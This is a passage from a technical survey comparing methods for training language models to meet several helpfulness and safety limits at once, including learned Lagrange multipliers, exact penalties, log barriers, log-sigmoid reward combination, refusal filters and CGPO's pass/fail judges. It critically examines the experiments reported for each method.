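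Randomizing between models can fill in the dent in the trade-off curve. If half of all requests go to the harmless policy and half to the harmful one, the average harm rate is 50% and the objective is at least 0.5, which beats the middle policy. The convergence guarantee in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* likewise applies to a policy drawn at random from the iterates. Randomizing is an unattractive way to meet a safety constraint, since half the users in the example would get a model that is always harmful.

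*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* bounds the duality gap by assuming a limit on the parameterization gap, the mismatch between what the network can express and an unrestricted policy. If this mismatch is small, the dents in the trade-off curve should be shallow. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO*, the theory also assumes that the dual function is strongly convex, which fails when two costs are duplicates. Nobody seems to have measured how deep the dents are for a real language model. They may be shallow, since a large network can learn to imitate a mixture of two models from samples of both.

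### How many runs a front takes

With $k$ thresholds and $m$ values for each, a full grid has $m^k$ points. Testing five values for each of three cost thresholds requires 125 training runs. At the 15 GPU-hours that Huang and colleagues needed per model, that would take one GPU 78 days. Ten costs with five values each would require almost ten million runs. A grid of fixed weights grows just as fast.

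Many of these runs would be wasted, because a threshold that the policy would meet anyway adds no new point. In the earlier example with two independent harms, any threshold above 73% has no effect. If a developer tries 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% for each harm, the 25 combinations produce only 16 different models. There are even fewer when the harms tend to occur together. In that version of the example, limiting the first harm to 20% lowers the second to 51%, so a 60% limit on the second also has no effect. Other combinations may be impossible to meet.

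The multipliers can help a developer decide which limit to train at next. In the example with one harm and $\beta = 1$, the objective is 0.007 at a 20% limit, with a multiplier of 2.39, and 0.5 at a 50% limit, with a multiplier of 1. For a 35% limit, the straight line between these points gives a lower bound of 0.25, and the tangents, whose slopes are the multipliers, give an upper bound of 0.35. The true value is 0.30. If the bounds are already close enough, the developer can skip the run at 35%. The lower bound is less reliable for a neural network, because the true curve could dip below the line between the two points.

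### Learned multipliers against fixed weights

In 2023, Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF's learned multiplier with reward shaping, their name for putting a fixed weight on the cost. They tested seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF did better than either.

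This result is a little surprising, since a multiplier that has settled should give the same policy as an equal fixed weight. Dai and colleagues attribute the result to the multiplier falling once the policy meets the constraint, which they say prevents the policy from overoptimizing for safety. But the best fixed weight may also lie between the values they tried. Safe RLHF also divides its combined score by $1 + \lambda$, while the formula for the fixed weights has no such division. If the code follows the formula, a weight of 100 makes the KL penalty about 100 times weaker relative to the rest of the signal, which makes overoptimization more likely. A run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's final value, and the same division, would have better tested whether learning the weight helps.

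The comparison also has only one point for Safe RLHF, so it doesn't show how the trade-off changes with the threshold. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* varies the threshold. It starts from a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2, continues training for 20 steps with a learned multiplier, and scores the results with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models.

| Threshold on cost | Average cost | Average reward |
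|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | 3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | 5.63 | 1.66 |

Looser limits led to more reward and more harm, as expected, but the amounts were unexpected. Loosening the threshold by 0.2 raised the average cost by 8.1, and a change of just 0.005 raised the average reward by 5.7. If training had converged with the limit active, the cost couldn't have risen by more than the threshold did. Twenty steps are probably too few to converge, so the threshold mostly influenced how the multiplier moved during training. Training also used a different cost model from the one that scored the results. Han's three harm budgets similarly produced harm rates in the right order but not at the specified levels.

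The sweep is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. A model trained with a fixed multiplier of 3 has an average cost of −10.6 and an average reward of 0.14, which is better on both measures than three of the four rows. Yet the paper reports that training with a learned multiplier and a threshold of 1.495 considerably improves on the fixed-weight model it starts from. The sweep may have used different settings, so it is weak evidence about the shape of the trade-off.

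### Predicting the front from stored responses

Solving the dual problem offline avoids most of the training runs, because a developer can compute the multipliers for a grid of thresholds and train only the models that look promising. Huang and colleagues tried this with a single safety constraint on Alpaca-7B, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

After finding the multiplier, MoCAN relabels existing pairs of responses. It marks the response with the higher combined score as preferred with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, then trains the language model on these artificial preferences with DPO. PECAN, the version without reward and cost models, instead uses language models trained separately for helpfulness and safety. Its scores measure how much more likely a response is under each of these models than under the reference model.

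Most of MoCAN's predictions matched the trained models. The points in the full results are unevenly spaced. Gains are measured in the cost model's units, relative to the reference model.

| Multiplier | Predicted safety gain | Measured gain, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
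| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Raising the multiplier from 0.35 to 0.50 adds 1.1 to the predicted safety gain, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00, an increase five times as large, adds only 0.85. With a multiplier of 0.10, training for helpfulness makes the model less safe. Keeping safety at the reference model's level requires a multiplier of about a third.

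Some of the flattening at the safe end may come from the method, which only reweights stored responses from the reference model and so can't predict an average safer than the safest stored response to each prompt. Huang and colleagues found that the estimated multipliers were too large, especially for demanding margins, when there were fewer than about 100 responses per prompt. A model trained with such a multiplier would be safer and less helpful than the developer asked for. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate.

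A larger multiplier made MoCAN's models safer but less helpful, according to the scoring models. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, MoCAN was the safest of the methods tested at any given level of helpfulness. The other methods included DPO trained on helpfulness or safety alone and the first-round Safe RLHF model. Because MoCAN had a series of models and Safe RLHF had only one, this is not quite a comparison of Pareto fronts.

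PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute to PECAN's scores. On held-out comparisons, the probabilities implied by PECAN's language models matched human choices less closely than those from the reward and cost models.

### Thresholds on finished responses

A developer can also keep the model as it is and filter its responses. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing several scores with their thresholds in a fixed order of priority. The first score above its threshold triggers a preset action, such as a refusal. If no score exceeds its threshold, the user gets the original response.

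Let $S_j$ be the scores, $t_j$ their thresholds and $V_j$ the cost of the action that filter $j$ triggers. The method solves

$$\min_{t_1,\dots,t_k} \mathbb{E}\big[V_0\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{all filters pass}\}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[V_j\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{filter } j \text{ is the first to trigger}\}\big] \le b_j,$$

where $V_0$ is the cost of returning the original response, $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each $b_j$ is a budget.

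These budgets limit refusals, whereas the thresholds discussed so far limit harm. Suppose each refusal counts as 1 toward the budget, and the budget for a violence filter is 0.1. The filter then blocks the 10% of responses with the highest violence scores, whether 1% or 40% of all responses were violent. A larger budget therefore makes the system stricter. The method always uses as much of each budget as it can, because a blocked response adds nothing to the objective.

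The fixed order makes the problem easy to solve because each threshold depends only on its own budget and the budgets before it. The method therefore needs $k$ simple searches over scores it has already computed. Earlier filters still affect later ones. If the first filter gets a larger budget, fewer responses reach the second, which can then be stricter within its own budget.

Joshi and colleagues tested three filters on Alpaca-7B, using 500 prompts to choose the thresholds and another 500 for testing. Two filters used harm scores from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. One score averaged the classifier's probabilities for violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other averaged its probabilities for non-violent crimes, defamation and privacy. The third filter used perplexity, which is high when Alpaca-7B assigned its own wording a low probability.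 All three filters triggered the same refusal. The Safe RLHF reward model measured how unhelpful each response or refusal was.

The team varied one budget at a time over 101 values, from 10% to 50% of the largest cost in the calibration data, and kept the other two at 10%. Averaged over ten random splits of the prompts, all three refusal costs came close to their budgets. The objective was also lower than with Learn then Test, a more general method that becomes conservative when it corrects for several tests. The full version of MultiRisk guarantees that each expected cost stays within its budget, provided new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. A simpler version without the guarantee performed almost as well.

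This is a rare test of three adjustable limits on a language model, and it shows that tracing a front takes little compute when no retraining is needed. Neither axis measures the harm that gets past the filters, although Joshi and colleagues describe the curves as trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. The objective counts only the unhelpfulness of responses that pass, so it also falls when fewer responses pass. A developer who wants violent content in at most 1% of responses would need to measure that separately. A filter that can only refuse also cannot turn a harmful answer into a safe and useful one, which training can sometimes do.

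### Whether other judges see the same trade-off

Fronts are often measured with the same scoring models used in training. Huang and colleagues computed MoCAN's multipliers, relabeled its training data and measured its results with the same reward and cost models. The measurements show that the procedure hits its targets, but errors in those models affect both training and evaluation. The problem is likely to be worst at the ends of the front, where training optimizes one score most strongly.

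The trade-off can disappear when an independent judge rates the models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* found no distinct front when GPT-4 was the judge, and the safer models also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The paper suggests this happened because all the test prompts were safety-sensitive and GPT-4 tends to rate safer models as more helpful. Even a small bias of this kind can reverse the measured trade-off. For example, if one unit of safety lowers true helpfulness by 0.3 units but the judge adds 0.5 to the helpfulness rating for it, measured helpfulness rises by 0.2.

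Huang and colleagues tested helpfulness on general instructions from AlpacaEval and safety on safety-related prompts from Safe RLHF. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, they still found a trade-off, which suggests that the choice of prompts matters a great deal. A refusal may be the best answer to a dangerous request in every respect, so the loss of helpfulness from excessive caution shows up mainly on ordinary requests. However, their two measures were not fully separate, because the instructions for judging safety also asked GPT-4-turbo to assess "helpfulness and quality" and to reward responses that followed the user's instructions.

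Human ratings are scarcer. Dai and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare the original Alpaca-7B with the models from all three rounds of Safe RLHF, then converted the results to Elo ratings. In helpfulness, GPT-4 rated the final model 245 points above Alpaca-7B and people rated it 364 points above, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons. In harmlessness, the differences were 268 points for GPT-4 and 238 for people. An error as large as the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's could change the slope of a front. The models also came from successive rounds with new data, so their ratings don't trace a front. None of the experiments in this section had people judge a series of models that differed only in their thresholds or weights.

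Average scores can hide problems that are visible in individual responses. Huang and colleagues asked several models how to write a convincing phishing email. MoCAN with a multiplier of 2, its safest setting, answered that this couldn't be done legally, then described how such emails gain a reader's trust. A model trained only for safety refused in broken English. A cost model might rate that refusal as very safe, and only a judge of overall quality would notice the broken English.

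### Who sets the limits

The sources contain little about who should choose a threshold or why. Joshi and colleagues leave the choice to the company or person who controls the system (the provider), according to its preferences and circumstances. They suggest using economic values for the costs where these are available. Their example is that an inconvenienced user might leave the service. Someone harmed by a response that passed the filters may not be a user, and the provider decides whether to count that person's loss.

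Researchers tend to choose the limits themselves. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* uses 1.495 because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a reasonable way to tune a method, but it gives up much of the advantage of a threshold. A developer who picks the most appealing of several finished models could do the same with models trained using fixed weights on reward and cost. The threshold then reflects the developer's preference about the trade-off rather than a standard set beforehand.

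Some limits have a firmer basis. A reward model's proxy point comes from measurements of where its score stops tracking quality. Requiring a new model to be at least as safe as the old one is a minimum that is easy to justify and explain. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, this requirement would have ruled out the setting with a multiplier of 0.10. Latham and Moharrami ask for a justified threshold for a protected group but don't say what would justify one.

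A front can inform this choice without settling it. Someone responsible for safety could set the limit first, and the developer could then report how much a slightly stricter or looser limit would change helpfulness. Both would have to agree on the prompts and the judge beforehand, because on safety-sensitive prompts judged by GPT-4, the stricter limit might appear not to reduce helpfulness at all.

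## Enforcing several requirements without learned multipliers

Learned multipliers can overshoot, interfere with one another, or grow without bound if a limit can't be met. Several methods avoid these problems by fixing in advance how training responds when a model fails a requirement. They differ most clearly in how they handle a model that fails one requirement but meets the others.

| Method | Pressure on the failing requirement | Pressure on the others |
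|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Its usual weight | Their usual weights |
| Learned multipliers | Rises until the average meets the limit | Falls to zero if slack remains |
| Fixed penalty above the threshold | The full penalty at once | None |
| Log barrier | A large weight that grows on a schedule | Small, and smaller with more slack |
| Sum of log-sigmoid rewards | Strongest on the worst responses | Weak on responses that do well |
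| Pass/fail judges | The failing response loses its whole reward | The failing response gets no credit for them |

### A fixed penalty above the threshold

Pandit and colleagues, whose criticism of pairwise cost models came up earlier, also replace the learned multiplier with a constant. With the usual KL penalty, their policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\big).$$

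Below the threshold, the last term is zero, so the cost does not affect training. Above it, the cost has its full weight $\lambda$ from the first update. The method uses one cost, but a second would add another term of the same kind.

The penalty has to be large enough, and strong duality gives the exact size. Let $v(\pi)$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit, and let $F$ be the objective without the last term. No policy can bring $F(\pi) - \lambda^* v(\pi)$ above the constrained optimum $F^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. Therefore

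$$F(\pi) - \lambda\, v(\pi) \le F^* - (\lambda - \lambda^*)\, v(\pi).$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\lambda^*$, every policy that violates the limit scores worse than the best policy that satisfies it. The penalized problem then has the same solution as the constrained one, and increasing $\lambda$ further does not change it. Such a penalty is called exact. With several costs, each penalty must exceed the optimal multiplier for its own constraint.

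In the earlier example with two independent harms and limits of 20%, both multipliers were 2.39. Penalties of 3 would hold each harm at exactly 20%. Fixed weights of 3, which never switch off, would push each down to 12%. Penalties of 2 would be too small and would leave each harm at 27%. On a real model, the developer doesn't know $\lambda^*$ beforehand and has to guess a high value for the penalties.

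Pandit and colleagues give a condition that doesn't involve $\lambda^*$. They claim that if no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the average cost exceeds its limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This holds if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The best compliant policy incurs no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can be optimal only if its extra reward, which is at most $R_{\max}$, at least equals its penalty. But the theorem also allows rewards as low as $-R_{\max}$, so the extra reward can reach $2R_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ must be at least $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The theorem also leaves out the KL term, which requires a further increase in $\lambda$.

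The condition can require a large penalty, such as 1,000 when rewards range from 0 to 10 and a yes/no cost may exceed its limit by at most one percentage point. Pandit and colleagues instead chose a moderate value by trial, without reference to $R_{\max}$.

Near the threshold, a large penalty also makes the update switch between the full penalty and none. A penalty of 30 would have to be active on about 8% of steps to exert the same average pressure as a multiplier of 2.39. This switching is rapid, whereas a learned multiplier swings slowly, and noisy cost estimates make the switching less predictable.

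Pandit and colleagues compared a penalty that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed penalty of 30. With the varying penalty, their cost model still classified many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, as unsafe. With the fixed penalty, it classified every response as safe, but helpfulness dropped a lot. An exact penalty on an average shouldn't have this effect, because it falls to zero once the average meets the limit. The code may penalize each response separately, or training may have ended before the policy settled. The comparison also changed both the size of the penalty and whether it varied.

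The main experiment has a similar problem because the new model differed from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its penalty. Human raters compared the models on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 54% of comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two changes to future work.

A fixed penalty has a clearer advantage when a limit is impossible to meet, because the weight on that requirement stays at $\lambda$ instead of growing throughout training as a learned multiplier would.

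### Log barriers

A log barrier adds a penalty that rises before a requirement fails. *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a language model on ordinary training text while requiring each of $k$ average rewards to reach a floor. If $z_i$ is the slack above floor $i$, the classical barrier adds $-\mu \log z_i$, which becomes infinite as the slack reaches zero, so training would have to start from a model that already meets every requirement. The paper's relaxed barrier continues as a straight line once the slack falls below $\mu^2$, so training can also start from a model that fails some of them.

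The gradient of this penalty gives each requirement an implied multiplier:

$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{\mu}{k\,\max(z_i,\; \mu^2)}.$$

With two requirements, the multipliers are as follows.

| Slack | $\mu = 0.1$ | $\mu = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Zero or negative | 5 | 50 |

Unlike a learned multiplier, which adds up past violations, this one depends only on the current slack. In practice it still lags somewhat, because the slack estimate is a moving average over recent batches. For an active constraint, the best policy keeps a slack of $\mu/(k\lambda_i^*)$. This slack shrinks as $\mu$ decreases, so the policy approaches the limit while still satisfying the constraint.

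The developer now has to choose a schedule for $\mu$. Training is unstable if $\mu$ starts very small, so Dhillon and colleagues lower it from 1 to $10^{-6}$ during the run. By the end, a failing requirement has a multiplier of 500,000, however small the failure. Gradient clipping limits the size of each step but not its direction, so a step that repairs one requirement can break another. To avoid neglecting the original task, each step trains on either the task or the constraints, chosen by a coin flip. The method has no convergence guarantee for language models.

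The first experiment used LLaMA-7B and set a minimum and a maximum for average response length. A weighted sum of rewards for length and brevity cannot enforce both limits, because equal weights cancel out and any other weights push length in only one direction. The barrier kept the average within all ten ranges tested, some only 12.5 tokens wide, with almost no loss of task performance. Individual responses still fell outside the ranges because the limits applied to averages.

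The second experiment directly compares this approach with learned multipliers. Each method had to reach minimum scores on two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The table shows the average task loss per token, so lower is better.

| Floors (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Learned multipliers | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 0.822 | 0.818 |
| 3, 3 | 0.822 | 0.814 |
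| 2, 4 | 0.825 | 0.820 |

The barrier did better each time, while the learned multipliers pushed the rewards further above their floors than necessary. The differences are tiny, though. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 across examples, so with about 1,700 test examples each average has a standard error of about 0.007. Testing both models on the same examples makes the comparison more precise than that, but the paper gives no paired analysis.

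Overshooting the floors suggests that the learned multipliers hadn't settled by the end of training. Dhillon and colleagues found them extremely sensitive to the learning rate. The experiment therefore suggests that the barrier is easier to tune, but it doesn't show that well-tuned multipliers would produce a worse model.

### Rewards that approximate a logical AND

A third approach changes the rewards so that a response has to do reasonably well on all of them. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) compare each reward with a reference score, roughly that of a response that is just good enough, and add up the transformed values:

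$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each sigmoid is the probability that a person prefers the response to the reference on aspect $i$. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, $u$ is the log probability that the response is good enough on every aspect, which makes the sum behave like a logical AND.

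Suppose response A is one point above the reference on both helpfulness and safety, while response B is six points above on helpfulness and two below on safety. B scores higher on a plain sum, 4 to 2, but A scores higher on the transformed sum because it has a 53% chance of being good enough on both, compared with 12% for B. More helpfulness can't raise B's score above A's, since B's helpfulness term is already close to its maximum of zero.

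The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, so an aspect three points below its reference has a weight of 0.95, and one three points above has a weight of 0.05. These weights shift in the same direction as learned multipliers, but separately for each response and without delay. They can't exceed 1, so a persistent failure doesn't gain the extra weight a multiplier would give it.

With a KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, this policy is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the response being good enough in every respect. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of A's probability to B's is multiplied by more than three million. The developer sets the reference scores and $\beta$ but cannot set a failure rate, which is known only after training. Overlapping rewards also count the same flaw twice.

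Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found substantial improvements over untransformed rewards when training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports transforming the rewards before summing them, but a plain sum is a weaker baseline than a well-run constrained method.

### A multiplier chosen for decoding

Another option is to keep the multiplier but take it out of training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA) calibrates one multiplier on stored responses and uses it to choose among new ones. Only the average cost is meant to meet the limit, so an individual response can exceed it and still be chosen. With the multiplier of 0.6 that LARA found for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a response with five more points of cost than another is still preferred if its reward is more than three points higher.

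In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the calibrated multiplier kept the cost within the limit. Smaller multipliers led to costs above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calibration is not exact for best-of-$n$ sampling, although the paper treats it as exact. Best-of-$n$ picks the top-scoring response instead of sampling from $\pi_\lambda$, so the average cost also depends on $n$, and the multiplier has no effect when $n = 1$.

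The paper also reports steering the model token by token. Doing this exactly would require averaging over every possible continuation of a partial response, so the calibrated multiplier is only a heuristic here. The scoring models rated the Llama model less helpful with this steering than without it.

Safe RLHF, which learns its multiplier during training, had the best balance of helpfulness and safety of all the methods tested, whether judged by the scoring models or by GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-$n$ responses hardly changed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. The paper's explanation is that GPT-4o-mini barely separates helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the scoring models may also be picking up differences that matter little to a reader.

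LARA's main advantage is that a developer can change the limit without retraining. But every request requires generating several responses, and the published method handles only one cost.

### Judges in Constrained Generative Policy Optimization

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, tested a much larger set of requirements at Meta. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), starts by sorting prompts into tasks. They argue that a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit a harmless question but can lead to a risky answer to a dangerous one. Each task has its own reward model, pass/fail judges and training settings. Math and coding, for example, get more responses per prompt and a looser KL limit than general chat.

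Some judges are simple programs that check the final answer to a math problem, run unit tests on code, or verify over 30 kinds of instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others are language models. A fine-tuned classifier checks for over-refusal, Llama 3 70B compares factual claims with verified information, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 checks for unsafe content. A response fails if any judge for its task rejects it. Formally, every response has to pass, so good responses can't make up for bad ones as they can when the limit applies to an average.

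Three optimizers use these verdicts, none with a learned multiplier.

The first, CRPG, is a policy-gradient method. It compares the reward model's score for a response with its score for a baseline response $\bar y$ to the same prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if every judge passes the response,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any offset that depends only on the prompt cancels, as it does with margins over the reference model. CRPG then reduces $R$ as the response becomes more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, reaching zero at a set limit. Finally, it subtracts the batch average. If four responses have values of 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, the average is 0.35, so training encourages the first two and discourages the others.

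The second optimizer, CODPO, applies DPO to a pair of newly generated responses, the highest-scoring one that passed and the lowest-scoring one that failed. It skips the prompt if none passed. The third, CRRAFT, discards every response that failed or strayed too far from the reference model, then fine-tunes only on the best one left.

This strictness has a drawback when failures are common. If only one response in a batch of 20 passes, with a value of 0.6, the average is 0.03 and CRPG barely discourages the other 19. If all 20 fail, the batch provides no training signal. A response that fails one of five judges gets the same value as one that fails all five. If a model met each of five independent requirements half the time, only about 3% of its responses would meet all five. Learned multipliers would still reward progress on each requirement separately.

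Xu and colleagues prove that CRPG approaches the best compliant policy and that its violation rate falls toward zero. They define compliance by the judges' verdicts, so the proof doesn't cover cases where a judge is wrong.

CGPO still uses fixed weights to add up the updates from different tasks. The developer sets these weights in advance, and they don't increase for a task that falls behind. Xu and colleagues suggest adapting them as future work.

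### The five-task experiment

The team trained Llama 3 70B on general chat, instruction following, math and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests. They used three reward models and, by their count, seven constraints. The PPO baseline ran for the same 600 steps with the same batch size, but it used no judges and only a single reward model trained on all the preference data.

| Measure | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
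|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat), % won | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts), % won | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| MATH, % correct | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval (coding), no examples, % | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples, % | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Safety violations, % | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| False refusals, % | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The abstract reports gains over PPO of 7.4% on AlpacaEval-2 and 12.5% on Arena-Hard, and a 5% gain on HumanEval. These figures don't describe a single model, since the Arena-Hard figure matches CRRAFT's lead in percentage points and the HumanEval figure is CRPG's. The AlpacaEval-2 figure doesn't match any of the detailed results, where CRPG leads PPO by 1.1 points and CRRAFT leads it by 18.4. CODPO did worse than PPO on both chat benchmarks.

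Without worked examples in the prompt, PPO's score fell to 0.6% on HumanEval and 0.2% on MBPP, another coding benchmark. With four examples, it still scored 66% and 62%. The model could evidently still write working code, so it had probably changed how it presented its answers. The score without examples was already very sensitive to presentation, since before reinforcement learning the model scored only 15% without examples but 70% with them. Better presentation therefore probably explains part of CRPG's rise to 76% as well.

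In an ablation, the team removed all the judges from CRPG and kept everything else. Zero-shot coding scores began to drop after about 180 steps, much as PPO's had, and math scores improved less than with the judges. The judges were therefore necessary to prevent the collapse, and splitting the prompts by task wasn't enough. But these judges know the right answers or run the code, so their benefit may come more from this extra information than from the hard constraints. Adding a reward for passing the tests would have been a useful comparison. The published ablation also covers only math and coding, where judges are most reliable.

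CGPO's results also depended on the starting model. Xu and colleagues got better results on nearly every benchmark when they ran 3,000 steps of DPO before CGPO than when they started CGPO directly from the supervised fine-tuned model. Starting from a model with much more DPO training gave higher scores at first but no better final results, and several scores fell late in training.

### Setting a target or setting a rule

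Without thresholds, a developer cannot directly set a limit for each requirement. In the last two rows of the table, CRPG produced 5% safety violations and 4% false refusals, while CODPO, using the same judges, produced 1% and 24%. A developer who wanted at most 2% of each would have to adjust the judges, task weights or optimizer and train again. Learned multipliers let the developer specify both limits directly, although the model may not meet them.

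The choice between a pass/fail judge and thresholds with multipliers probably depends on the requirement. A pass/fail judge suits requirements that every response can meet and a program can check, such as a required format or a passing unit test. Over-refusal and borderline harm are rates to keep low, and reducing one tends to raise the other, so thresholds and multipliers suit them better. A developer can use both methods in one run.

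There is little direct evidence that these methods work better than learned multipliers. The log-barrier study compares its method with learned multipliers on two learned rewards. LARA is compared with Safe RLHF on only one cost, and LARA works at decoding while Safe RLHF works in training. Xu and colleagues argue that learned multipliers need extensive tuning, but they compared CGPO only with PPO and DPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* later reported that a hard-gated reward did worse than learned constraints, though on a driving task.
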